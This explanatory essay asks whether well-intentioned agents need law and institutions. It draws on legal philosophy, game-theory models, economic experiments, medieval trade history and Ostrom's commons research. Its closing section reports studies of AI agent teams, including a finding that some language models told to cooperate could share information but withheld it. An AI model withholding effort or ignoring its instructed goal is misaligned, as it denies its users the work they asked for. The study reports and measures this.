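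John Finnis gives a more general reason in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He argues that a group can choose between different ways of coordinating only if its members are unanimous or somebody has authority to decide. Suppose a town's doctors have to plan a vaccination campaign, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given plan. Ten doctors would all accept it about 35 per cent of the time, and a hundred about once in 38,000 attempts. Finnis thinks intelligent and dedicated people may need authority more than others do, because they think of more good plans.

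In *Legality* (2011), Scott Shapiro describes law as a form of planning for communities whose moral problems have solutions that are complex, contentious or arbitrary. The vaccination campaign has all three kinds of problem. Working out how many doses each clinic needs is complex, and people will argue about whether nurses or the elderly should go first. The choice of which street goes on Monday is arbitrary, but somebody has to make it. A plan is useful only if people follow it without reopening the questions it settled. A nurse who stops every morning to reconsider whether the elderly should have gone first loses most of the benefit of the plan, even if her reasons are good.

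None of this shows that human law could do without threats, and Raz himself thought it could not. Frederick Schauer's *The Force of Law* (2015) starts from law's need for threats. According to Thomas Adams, in *Coercive Law*, Schauer never quite denies that law without coercion is possible. He argues that legal philosophers should study what law is typically like instead of what it must be like, and coercion is certainly typical. Adams suggests that Schauer wins the argument only by changing the subject.

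Schauer's shift to typical cases is reasonable for understanding the law of a country like England or Brazil. It doesn't help answer whether well-intentioned agents need institutions and rules, because that question is about untypical cases.

Kenneth Einar Himma argues that nothing counts as a legal system unless it backs some of its rules with sanctions. In his view, the function of law is to keep the peace among self-interested people when goods are scarce, and only sanctions can do this. Adams doubts that law has a single function, and compares Himma's position to holding that a fruit bowl must contain apples because apples are the most typical fruit. Himma's argument is about self-interested people, so it gives no reason to think that angels would need sanctions to live in peace.

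The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni imagines a country of ordinary people where terrorists disable the police and army for several years. Crime increases, but most people still obey the law out of solidarity. The legislature meets, people make contracts and wills, and arbitrators settle disputes. This country still seems to have law, though we can't tell from the example how long it would last.

### How a court could work without police

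A court with no police might still rely on ordinary people to punish rule-breakers. Third-party punishment is a penalty, from criticism to exclusion, imposed by someone other than the victim. In *What is Law?* (2012), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast built a model in which this is the only enforcement. They wanted to explain legal order in places without a strong state, such as medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the towns served by merchant courts.

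In their model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers. Suppose he is a miller and they are bakers. Every week each baker pays £100 in advance for flour that is worth £200 to her, and a proper delivery costs the miller £50. In one week out of five, he gets a chance to save the £50 on a particular baker's order by doing something that makes the flour worthless to her. He never gets this chance with both bakers in the same week.

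The bakers would rather buy from a miller who cheats than go without flour. If he cheats whenever he can, a baker's flour is worth £160 a week on average, so she still gains £60. If he never cheats, she gains £100.

One baker cannot deter the seller by refusing to buy from him for a week. Suppose he values next week's money at 90 per cent of this week's. Losing one baker's custom for a week costs him £45, less than the £50 he saved by cheating, while losing both bakers' custom costs him £90. The victim could stay away for longer, but each extra week would cost her another £60, and her threat would at best protect only herself.

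The other baker has no obvious reason to join in. She doesn't care about the victim, and a week without flour costs her £60. Even the victim has no obvious reason to carry out the threat, because her money is already gone.

Hadfield and Weingast also account for disagreement about what counts as cheating, which most models of this kind leave out. Flour that arrives a day late ruins the week of a baker who keeps no stock, but a baker with a full storeroom would hardly notice. The miller cannot easily find out what either baker would object to, nor can the bakers easily find this out about each other. A baker's announcement that the miller had wronged her would not be enough, because he cannot avoid conduct if he cannot predict that she will object to it.

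Their solution is a classification institution, which is whatever tells a group what conduct counts as punishable, such as a guild, village elders or a supreme court. Here it only publishes its standards and decides complaints, and it cannot enforce anything. Each baker resolves to buy nothing from the miller for a week whenever the institution finds that the miller has wronged either baker.

A selfish baker would keep to this rule even when the victim was somebody else, because staying away from the miller shows that she still thinks the institution's standards are worth supporting. If she carries on buying, the miller and the other baker will conclude that she has given up on those standards. Nobody will then expect another joint boycott, and the miller will be free to cheat her as well. So she gives up £60 this week to keep a protection worth up to £40 in every later week. If she discounts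 the future as the miller does, that protection is worth up to £360 to her today.

The institution's standards will not match her own exactly. If they cover only half of what she regards as cheating, the protection is worth £180, which is still more than £60. She should support any standards that cover at least a sixth of it. If she is only 75 per cent sure that the other baker will join the boycott, the standards have to cover about 22 per cent. She can therefore accept quite poor standards if she expects the other baker to join. If the miller believes that both bakers will boycott him, he avoids anything the institution would condemn, so they rarely have to do it.

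### What makes the standards worth supporting

The bakers will keep paying for boycotts only if the institution has certain features. The table gives the main ones.

| Feature | What it means | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | People can work out how the standards apply to new cases | A baker cannot tell whether they will cover the problems she expects to have |
| Stability | Today's standards are a good guide to next year's | She would be paying to protect standards that may soon disappear |
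| Clarity | Every case has one answer, and somebody has the final say | One baker boycotts, the other does not, and each misunderstands why |
| Neutrality | Those who make the rulings gain nothing from them | Rulings become harder to predict, so people stop coordinating on them |
| Impersonal reasoning | The same facts lead to the same answer, whoever applies the standards | Everybody has to ask the institution about every case |
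| Openness | Those involved can explain their own circumstances | A baker with unusual needs expects the rulings to ignore them |

Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller had already described several of these features as characteristic of law. They usually argued that people cannot follow rules that are secret or constantly changing, or that partial judges are unfair. The bakers in Hadfield and Weingast's model, who have no interest in fairness, want a neutral judge because they can predict her decisions.

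The proof covers only the simplest case, in which everyone can learn the correct classification before acting. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that some ambiguity would be tolerable. But if the bakers sometimes read the standards differently, a baker who fails to boycott may have made an honest mistake, and the other baker cannot tell whether to give up on her. Hadfield and Weingast's claims about openness and impersonal reasoning are interpretations of the model. They also do not explain how such an institution would get started.

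A more serious limitation is that the miller has only two customers and both have to act, so each baker knows that the protection will fail if she does nothing. If the miller had fifty customers and could ignore the absence of a few, each customer might leave the boycott to the others, and the free-rider problem would return.

The standards also need to protect only the people whose help is necessary. Hadfield and Weingast describe two elite buyers and a peasant buyer. If the elite buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the institution can treat cheating the peasant as acceptable and still keep all the support it needs. Such a legal order can be general, stable and clear, but still unjust.

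### What is left when everyone means well

The buyers and the seller are selfish by design. Other scholars had explained the rule of law by supposing that people have a taste for fairness or for obeying rules. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, object that this doesn't explain where such preferences come from. That is a good reason to start with selfish people, but it leaves open how much of what the institution does depends on their selfishness.

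Deterrence is the first thing that becomes unnecessary as people come to care about each other. If the miller cheats, he saves £50 and a baker loses £200, so once he cares about her more than a quarter as much as he cares about himself, he will stop without the threat of a boycott.

The supplier can still ruin the baker's week by accident if he doesn't know that a day's delay matters to her. He could ask, and she would answer truthfully, but he would have to ask every customer about every possible change, and some wouldn't know until it happened. He can instead follow a public standard for lateness, and a baker whom it doesn't suit can ask for different terms. If a delivery still goes wrong, he may honestly believe that the flour met the standard while she honestly believes that it didn't. They are then in the same position as the neighbours with the boundary, and need someone to decide who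 bears the loss.

Well-meaning people also have to coordinate their responses when somebody causes harm unintentionally. Suppose one of the town's ten bakers suspects that the miller's grain has a poisonous fungus, while the miller sincerely believes it is clean. Nobody wants to punish him, but the bakers have to decide whether to stop buying. If each decides alone, some may go on selling dangerous bread. And if the grain is clean, at least one baker may still wrongly condemn it, which becomes more likely as the number of bakers grows, as in the unilateralist's curse. An inspector whom they all trust would let them stop together and tell them when to start buying again. The people of Prejuria, who shunned Ms. Powers for a year, had nobody to coordinate them in this way.

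Most of the features in the table are as useful to these bakers as to the selfish ones. They still need predictable standards that they can apply to new cases, and an inspector with no stake in the result. Goodwill also removes the model's worst feature, because a baker who cares about the peasant will stop buying the miller's flour when it makes the peasant ill, whether or not anyone needs the peasant's help in return.

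Threats would still be useful against some well-intentioned agents. They would probably not move Kavka's uncompromising people, who believe that something more important is at stake, but they could work on loyal agents, such as the twenty fishing families who overfish the bay for the sake of their own children. These parents would limit their catch, out of the same love that had made them overfish, if they expected the punishment to take more food from their children than overfishing provided. The other families could punish overfishing themselves by refusing to trade with anyone who took too much, but they would first have to agree on a limit.

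## What have human communities and experiments shown?

Experimenters have put real people in positions like those of the imaginary bakers and fishing families, and historians have studied merchants and villagers who faced similar situations. Few of these researchers asked whether the people meant well. Many assumed that everyone was selfish, so for each study it is worth asking whether kinder people would have done any better.

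### A game in which everyone wants the same outcome

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students play a large version of the stag hunt ten times. Each student secretly chose a number from 1 to 7, representing her effort. She earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times her own number. After each round, the students learned only the group's lowest number.

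| Her choice | Lowest choice is 7 | Lowest choice is 4 | Lowest choice is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Everyone choosing 7 is an equilibrium, and all the players prefer it to the six other equilibria, in which everyone chooses the same lower number. In the first round 31 per cent of the students chose 7, but someone in every group chose 4 or less. By the tenth round 72 per cent were choosing 1, and the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups.

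The students seem to have understood the game. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, nearly everyone learned to choose 7, and when they restored it, the students' choices fell sharply again. Group size also mattered a great deal. When the same two students played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to players' doubt about what the others will do (strategic uncertainty) and models how they adapt to it from round to round.

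Nobody measured whether the students cared about one another, but we can calculate how much caring would have helped. Suppose a student in a group of 15 is deciding between 7 and 1, and thinks each of the others will independently choose 7 with probability *q* and otherwise choose 1. If she cares only about her own money, she should choose 7 when *q* is above 95 per cent. If she wants to maximise the group's total, *q* only has to be above 78 per cent. But only 31 per cent chose 7 at the start, so even a perfectly unselfish student who knew this would have had no reason to choose 7.

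Talking makes people much better at coordinating, at least in pairs. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992) had two players each choose between a safe option worth 800 points and a risky one worth 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Pairs who could not communicate almost never both chose the risky option. When one player could make a non-binding announcement of her choice beforehand, both chose it about half the time, and when both players could, about nine times in ten.

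Larger groups may need one person to propose a plan for everyone. In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), Brandts and Cooper let groups of employees slide into low effort, then gave each group a manager who could raise their bonuses for coordinating or send them messages. Messages worked better than bonuses, and the most effective ones asked for a specific, high level of effort and pointed out that everyone would gain from it. Such a manager has some authority, because the employees look to her for a plan, but she doesn't have to punish anyone.

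A market can also lead people to coordinate on a good outcome. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to play a related game, in which payoffs depended on the group's median choice. Bidders pushed the price so high that they could earn it back only in the best equilibrium, and the winners then played that equilibrium. Each winner could infer from the price that the others expected to do well too.

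### Promises and punishments

In these games nobody gains by cheating once the others cooperate. Thomas Hobbes was thinking of cases where people can gain by cheating when he wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that covenants without the sword are "but words". *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this claim with a shared resource that people are tempted to overuse, such as a fishery.

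Eight players each had 25 tokens a round. A token in a safe investment earned 5 units. If the group put *X* tokens into a common pool, the pool earned 23*X* − *X*²/4 units, which the players shared in proportion to the tokens each had put in. This was 18*X* − *X*²/4 units more than the same tokens would have earned in the safe investment. The surplus is greatest, at 324 units, when the group puts in 36 tokens. But each player can then gain at the others' expense by adding more. In equilibrium, selfish players put in 8 tokens each, or 64 in total, and the surplus falls to 128 units, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

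The table gives the average surplus as a share of the maximum. In games that allowed punishment, players could pay a fee to impose a larger fine on another player. The last column subtracts both the fees and the fines.

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
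| Punish, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then punish under a system they had chosen | 93% | 90% |

Talking alone more than doubled the surplus these players got from the pool, so Hobbes was wrong about them. Players who could fine each other but not talk ended up worse off than players who could do neither. Without an agreed limit, they had no common idea of what deserved a fine, and some seem to have fined others in revenge. Players who had agreed on a limit and on penalties for exceeding it rarely needed to fine anyone.

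The figure of 90 per cent comes from a few groups that chose to have penalties, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with. The broader finding is better supported. Janssen, Lee and Tyson report that experimenters have replicated the effects of talk and costly punishment in many kinds of social dilemma, although conventional economic theory predicted that neither would make any difference.

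These players were probably a mixture of the willing and the selfish. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked 44 students how much they would contribute to a common project for each amount the others might give. About half gave more when the others gave more, and about 30 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did. If 30 per cent of people are like this, about 94 per cent of random groups of eight will include at least one of them. So the experiments show what mixed groups need. A group in which everyone was willing to do their share would still have to agree on how many tokens that was, but it might have little use for fines.

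### The law merchant

Unlike players in a laboratory, medieval merchants often couldn't see what the group had done. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, traders from much of Europe met at the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. Some promised to deliver goods or pay for them later, and a trader who broke such a promise might never come back. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) explain how a judge might have kept merchants honest even though he could not compel those who were absent.

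Their model starts from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an honest deal earns each of two merchants 10 coins. If one cheats, he earns 30 and the other loses 30, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. No two merchants meet twice. If they all knew one another's records, they could refuse to deal honestly with a cheat, and fear of this would keep them honest as long as they traded often enough. If they knew nothing about one another's records, a cheat's next partner would treat him like anyone else, so they would all cheat.

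A judge who keeps records can restore honest trade in five steps:

1. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge 2 coins to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. If both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment, they deal honestly. Otherwise they don't do business.
3. A merchant whose partner cheats him can complain, which costs him 5 coins, but only if he asked the judge before the deal.
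4. The judge establishes what happened and orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat is free to refuse, but the judge then records the unpaid judgment, and nobody will trade with him again.

The damages must be at least 20 coins, because cheating earns a merchant 20 more than honesty. This is also enough to get the victim to complain, which takes at least 5 coins. But the damages must not exceed the value of the cheat's future trade, or he will give up that trade rather than pay. Each future deal is worth 8 coins to him after he has paid the judge. If he values each deal at δ times the one before it, all his future deals are worth 8δ/(1 − δ) today.

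If δ is 0.9, his future trade is worth 72 coins, so any damages from 20 to 72 coins will keep him honest. If δ is 0.6, it is worth only 12 coins, and damages large enough to deter him are more than he would pay. The system works in this example if δ is at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

In general, let an honest deal be worth 1 and cheating an honest partner be worth α. If *Q* is the cost of asking the judge, *C* the cost of complaining and *f*(*J*) what it costs a cheat to pay damages of *J*, then honesty is an equilibrium when

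(1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and *f*(*C*).

Milgrom and colleagues show that honesty can be an equilibrium even in quite unpromising conditions. In one of their examples, cheating earns seven times as much as honesty, asking the judge costs a third of the profit, complaining costs three times the profit, and half of any property handed over as damages is lost in the transfer. Honesty is still an equilibrium if δ, the weight traders give to the next period's payoff relative to this one's, is at least 0.9.

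The rule in the third step, that only a merchant who asked about his partner's record may complain, prevents free-riding. Checking a partner's record helps deter him from cheating other people, so a selfish merchant would rather leave the checking to others. Under the rule, a merchant who skips the check to save 2 coins can't complain if he is cheated, so his partner has no reason to treat him honestly.

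A judge might also be dishonest. He could threaten to report a false unpaid judgment against an honest merchant unless the merchant paid a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues find an equilibrium in which merchants refuse, because anyone who pays once expects the judge to demand another bribe. Making the threat then gains the judge nothing and loses him a fee. With δ at 0.9 in the example above, this equilibrium exists as long as cheating earns no more than 74 coins. Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide real unpaid judgments.

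Everyone in Milgrom and colleagues' model is selfish. The paper notes that even honest merchants have disputes, but the model leaves these out, since its judge always discovers who cheated. Merchants who knew one another to be honest could stop paying to look up records, but they would still want someone to decide whether a damp bale of wool was of the promised quality.

In the model, a state that can seize a cheat's property saves every merchant the 2 coins he would otherwise spend on each deal. Milgrom and colleagues therefore argue that state enforcement was important mainly because it made trade cheaper to police, and that contracts were already enforceable before it.

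### Did the fairs work this way?

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and by the 1170s they had also appointed special wardens for the fairs. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Even Milgrom and colleagues note that the fairs' authorities locked up merchants caught cheating. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* adds that some research casts doubt on whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code.

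Merchants had some choice of judge, because town and church courts operated alongside the count's. Foreigners sometimes chose the town courts. In 1278, for example, a Florentine merchant declared before the mayor's court in Provins that he and his partners had received payment of a debt. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged the courts to be impartial. But all these courts were public bodies, so the fairs are a poor example of private justice.

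The counts did use exclusion where their soldiers could not go. When people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed some Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenza's merchants from the fairs unless the victims received compensation. His threat resembles the one in the model, except that it would have punished many merchants who had no part in the robbery. The fairs suggest that losing access to a good market was a serious threat even across the Alps, but they do not show that a court can do without force.

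### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Historians know about them almost entirely from documents found in the Geniza, a room attached to a synagogue in Old Cairo where people left discarded writings that might contain the name of God.

A medieval merchant in Cairo could avoid a voyage by having an agent in Palermo sell his goods. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that such merchants dealt with this by forming a coalition. Its members hired only one another as agents, and none would hire an agent who had cheated any member.

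In Greif's theory, merchants don't have to sacrifice anything to take part in this boycott, whereas the two bakers had to go without flour to punish the miller. An agent with a clean record stays honest partly because he would lose future work by cheating. A known cheat has little future work to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Even a merchant who cares nothing about the victim therefore prefers to hire somebody else.

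Greif's best-known example is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. Other traders heard that he had embezzled a Maghribi elder's money, and according to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as an agent. Abūn complained in a letter that nobody had ever been repudiated as much as he had.

Edwards and Ogilvie rejected this account in a 2008 working paper, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, and a 2011 journal article with the same title. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. Some traders did belong to a network of trusted associates, but it had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders. The traders also went to court, with both Jewish and Muslim courts open to them, and they often drew up formal partnerships setting out each partner's investment and share of the profits. The historian Moshe Gil, whom Edwards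 and Ogilvie cite, describes Muslim authorities sending soldiers to make a debtor pay.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that he had always said the traders used courts. In his view, the question is whether courts could keep a distant agent honest when the merchant could not see what he was doing. He says the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite describe only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. In his earlier rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, he reported that less than one per cent of the documents' content concerns any legal activity.

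Neither side can easily prove its case with these counts. By Greif's account, Edwards and Ogilvie now argue that the surviving documents are too unrepresentative to show how much the traders relied on law. That worry is fair, since the documents are papers that people threw into a storeroom. A court can also influence many agreements without hearing many cases, because people settle when they know how a judge would rule.

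They also disagree about Abūn's letter. Edwards and Ogilvie took it to show that somebody had accused him in a court of law, but Greif says the letter's Arabic word, *majlis*, could mean any gathering place. Other scholars see some truth in both views. Goldberg (2011) finds in *Making Reputation Work* that the merchants did use reputation to enforce agreements, but not in the way Greif proposed. The description of Goldberg (2012), her book on the same merchants, mentions both gossip and legal mechanisms. After studying more than 200 letters, Bernstein (2019) argues in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* that a network of tight local clusters with a few links between them could have supported the trade with little or no use of public courts.

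On balance, the evidence suggests that reputation did much to sustain cooperation among people who also had courts to turn to. Greif himself thinks the courts helped reputation work by making misconduct public and helping to define what counted as misconduct. Hadfield and Weingast gave their classification institution a similar role.

We can't tell how well-intentioned these traders were. One agent explained that he had acted to make sure "it would not be said about me" that he had disobeyed orders. Either a dishonest man afraid of exposure or an honest man proud of his reputation could have written this.

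Abūn's case also shows how gossip might harm an innocent person. According to a passage from Goldberg that Greif quotes, he cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network of associates. The traders who dropped him may have been sincere, like the people of Prejuria who shunned Ms. Powers. Even without soldiers, a trusted court could at least have told everyone at once that he had been cleared.

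### Villages that govern their own commons

Elinor Ostrom, who ran the experiments with tokens, also studied communities that had long managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official could fine anyone who broke the rule, and he kept half the money.

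She also describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who used to fight over the best fishing sites. They listed sites far enough apart that the boats' nets would not interfere with each other. Every September they drew lots for starting positions, and each boat then moved along one site every day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. If a fisher found someone else at a good site on his day there, he would object at once, and others would support him because the same thing could happen to them.

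The Alanya rule would help even fishers who wished one another well, because without it two of them could still turn up at the same site. Törbel's fine deals more with temptation. Ostrom compared communities that lasted with others that failed and identified eight "design principles" that the lasting ones tended to share.

| Principle | What it means | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Rules |
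| Fit with local conditions | The rules suit the place, and people who benefit more contribute more | Rules |
| Participation | Most users can help to change the rules | Authority |
| Monitoring | Those who watch the resource are users or answer to them | Assurance |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated ones bring larger penalties | Penalties |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Authority |
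| Recognition | Outside governments let the users organise themselves | Freedom from outside interference |
| Nested organisation | Large resources have several layers of organisation | Authority |

Only one of Ostrom's eight principles is about penalties, and it calls for a small first penalty. Ostrom thought a mild fine reminded people of the rule without driving them away, and a user who had broken it in an emergency could pay the fine and remain in good standing. Monitoring catches offenders, but it also lets farmers see when their neighbours are taking only their share of water, which gives them less reason to take extra themselves.

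Other researchers then tested the list on many more communities. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and found the principles well supported. It recommended splitting each of three principles in two. For example, the principle about boundaries would become one about who belongs to the community and another about where its forest ends. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom (2009) reported that about two thirds of the studies in an early version of this review confirmed the pattern.

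This is good evidence that communities with these features tend to last, but weaker evidence that the features are the cause. A village whose people already trust one another may find it easier to look after a forest and to set up a fair way of settling disputes. The reviews also cannot show that communities would manage without a state. The seventh principle, that the government should leave the users alone, presupposes a government, and in many places that government also protects users from outsiders who would take the resource by force.

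The villagers Ostrom studied were ordinary people with temptations to cheat, yet their penalties were mild. If farmers who might well steal water can usually manage with small fines, well-intentioned farmers should need even less. They would still need boundaries, a timetable for the water and a way to settle arguments about it.

### Can a rule drive out goodwill?

Rules and penalties can be wasteful, and they might also do harm by giving people who would have behaved well anyway a reason to stop. The best-known evidence is *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which recorded how many parents arrived late to collect their children from ten day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing.

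Late arrivals at the centres with the fine rose to about twice their earlier number and stayed high after those centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. There was no such rise at the four centres without a fine.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them think of the extra time as something they could buy. They went on thinking this way after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer another explanation. Parents may never have known what the centre would do if they were often late, and they inferred from the fine that nothing worse was coming. On this view, they had arrived on time more out of caution than consideration. The study recorded arrival times but not motives, so we cannot tell from it which explanation is right. A much larger fine would presumably have made the parents punctual.

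Falk and Kosfeld (2006) came closer to measuring goodwill in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a small minimum or leave the choice open. A selfish agent would give exactly the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise. The table shows the average number of points agents gave.

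| Minimum the principal could impose | Given when she left the choice open | Given when she imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Imposing a minimum of 5 points halved what the principal received. The selfish agents gave her a little more, but the generous ones cut back by much more. Many of the agents who cut back said they had felt distrusted or restricted. A minimum of 20 raised the average because the extra points from selfish agents made up for the loss from generous ones. Agents also reacted much less badly when the experimenters set the minimum, so they seem to have objected less to the limit than to the principal's decision to impose it.

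The effect has only partly replicated. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in a paper also called *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the experiment four times and again found that some agents gave less when the principal controlled them, but the reduction was usually too small to cancel the benefit of control.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) surveyed 50 experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* and found that incentives often weaken people's concern for others and sometimes, though less commonly, strengthen it. One reason they give is that people draw conclusions from an incentive about whoever imposed it. A boss who installs a time clock may reveal that she expects her staff to cheat. Ostrom's players, who had agreed on their own penalties, had less reason to take offence at them.

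This loss of goodwill matters more for well-intentioned people than for selfish ones, since only people with some goodwill can lose it. But most of this evidence is about fines and controls. Rules such as driving on the left or drawing lots for the best places to fish don't imply that anyone is untrustworthy.

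## Do AI agents that are meant to cooperate fail without rules?

Few of the experiments on people measured what the participants wanted. Researchers who study AI agents can at least write down each agent's goal, run the same group many times and change one thing at a time. Most of these agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher can start several copies of one model, give each its own role, and let them message one another.

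However, an agent does not always pursue the goal in its instructions. If ten agents are told to help one another and the work still goes badly, they may have been unable to help or may not have been trying. Only failures by agents that were trying to help can show that well-intentioned agents need rules.

### Teams with one task

Programmers often split a job, such as writing an app, among several AI agents. One might write the code while another tests it. These agents all share a goal, like the two nurses who had to decide which of them would fetch the blood.

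In 2025 Cemri and co-authors catalogued the ways teams of AI agents fail. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) reports that the catalogue covers 1,642 records of teams at work, from seven software frameworks, and distinguishes 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups, which *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) lists as specification, misalignment between agents, and verification. Roughly, the team starts with unclear instructions, its members misunderstand or ignore one another, or nobody checks the result properly.

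In one of the records, a coding agent scheduling a program to run daily entered the time in hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The testing agent checked the schedule without first checking the format. Both agents were working towards the same program. With a rule to check formats first, the tester would have caught the error, but the coding agent would not have made it if it had known the format.

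It is therefore hard to tell how many of these failures are failures of cooperation. After setting aside 258 records in which the second "agent" only ran code, Ishfaq and Melo examined 242 that the catalogue labels as misalignment between agents. They found 39 in which one agent had clearly failed to allow for what another knew, believed or intended, and another 21 that were ambiguous. The true number is probably higher, because they counted a case only if they could also identify a better action. Still, many teams seem to have received the label even though no member clearly misread another.

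A team also uses more computing power than a single agent, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount. Ishfaq and Melo conclude from earlier studies that the simpler system generally performs better in such comparisons. One alternative to a team is a single agent that tries several times and keeps its best answer.

Suppose one agent has a 40 per cent chance of completing a job. Five independent attempts will include at least one success about 92 per cent of the time. If a team of five instead divides the job into five stages, and each stage succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all five stages will succeed only about 59 per cent of the time, even though each member is much more reliable than the agent working alone.

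This example overstates the advantage of a single agent, because somebody has to recognise the successful attempt. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which extra attempts did not reliably help, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had worked. Some jobs are also too big for one agent. But where one agent can do the whole job, a programmer can avoid the coordination problem by using one agent instead of a team, which the hospital could not do with its two nurses.

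Written rules help with some of a team's problems. Ishfaq and Melo report that defined roles and standard procedures reduce design failures. But agents still misread one another, and even when their messages arrive, they often fail to combine what they each know. Albayaydh and colleagues point out that researchers described such difficulties decades before language models existed. Teams of language models have further difficulties because they get their roles in ordinary language and communicate through implicit conventions rather than formally verified ones.

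Many of the catalogue's records come from older models, including GPT-4o and CodeLlama. The records show how teams can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often teams of the newest models fail.

### When helping is free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, made helping as easy as they could. Ten copies of one model each hold some of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and hand in finished tasks, without limit or penalty. A public directory shows which agent holds each piece, and an agent that sends a piece keeps a copy.

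An agent earns $10,000 in simulated revenue for each task it hands in and nothing for helping. But the researchers told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole group and to cooperate. An agent's best policy is therefore to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and hand in each task as soon as it is complete. A program that follows this simple policy completes 204 tasks.

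The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate inability from unwillingness. In one version, the system asked for every missing piece on the agents' behalf. The agents mainly had to answer, so a low score suggested unwillingness. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully. The agents only had to ask and hand in their work, so a low score suggested inability.

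They also tried two remedies on the original game: a three-line protocol that spelled out the best policy, and a $1,000 bonus for each piece of information an agent sent. The table shows each model's output as a percentage of 204 tasks.

| Model | Original game | System asks | System answers | Protocol | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
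| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |

The first three models did very well when the system answered on their behalf and badly when it only asked on their behalf. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models could cooperate but withheld information.

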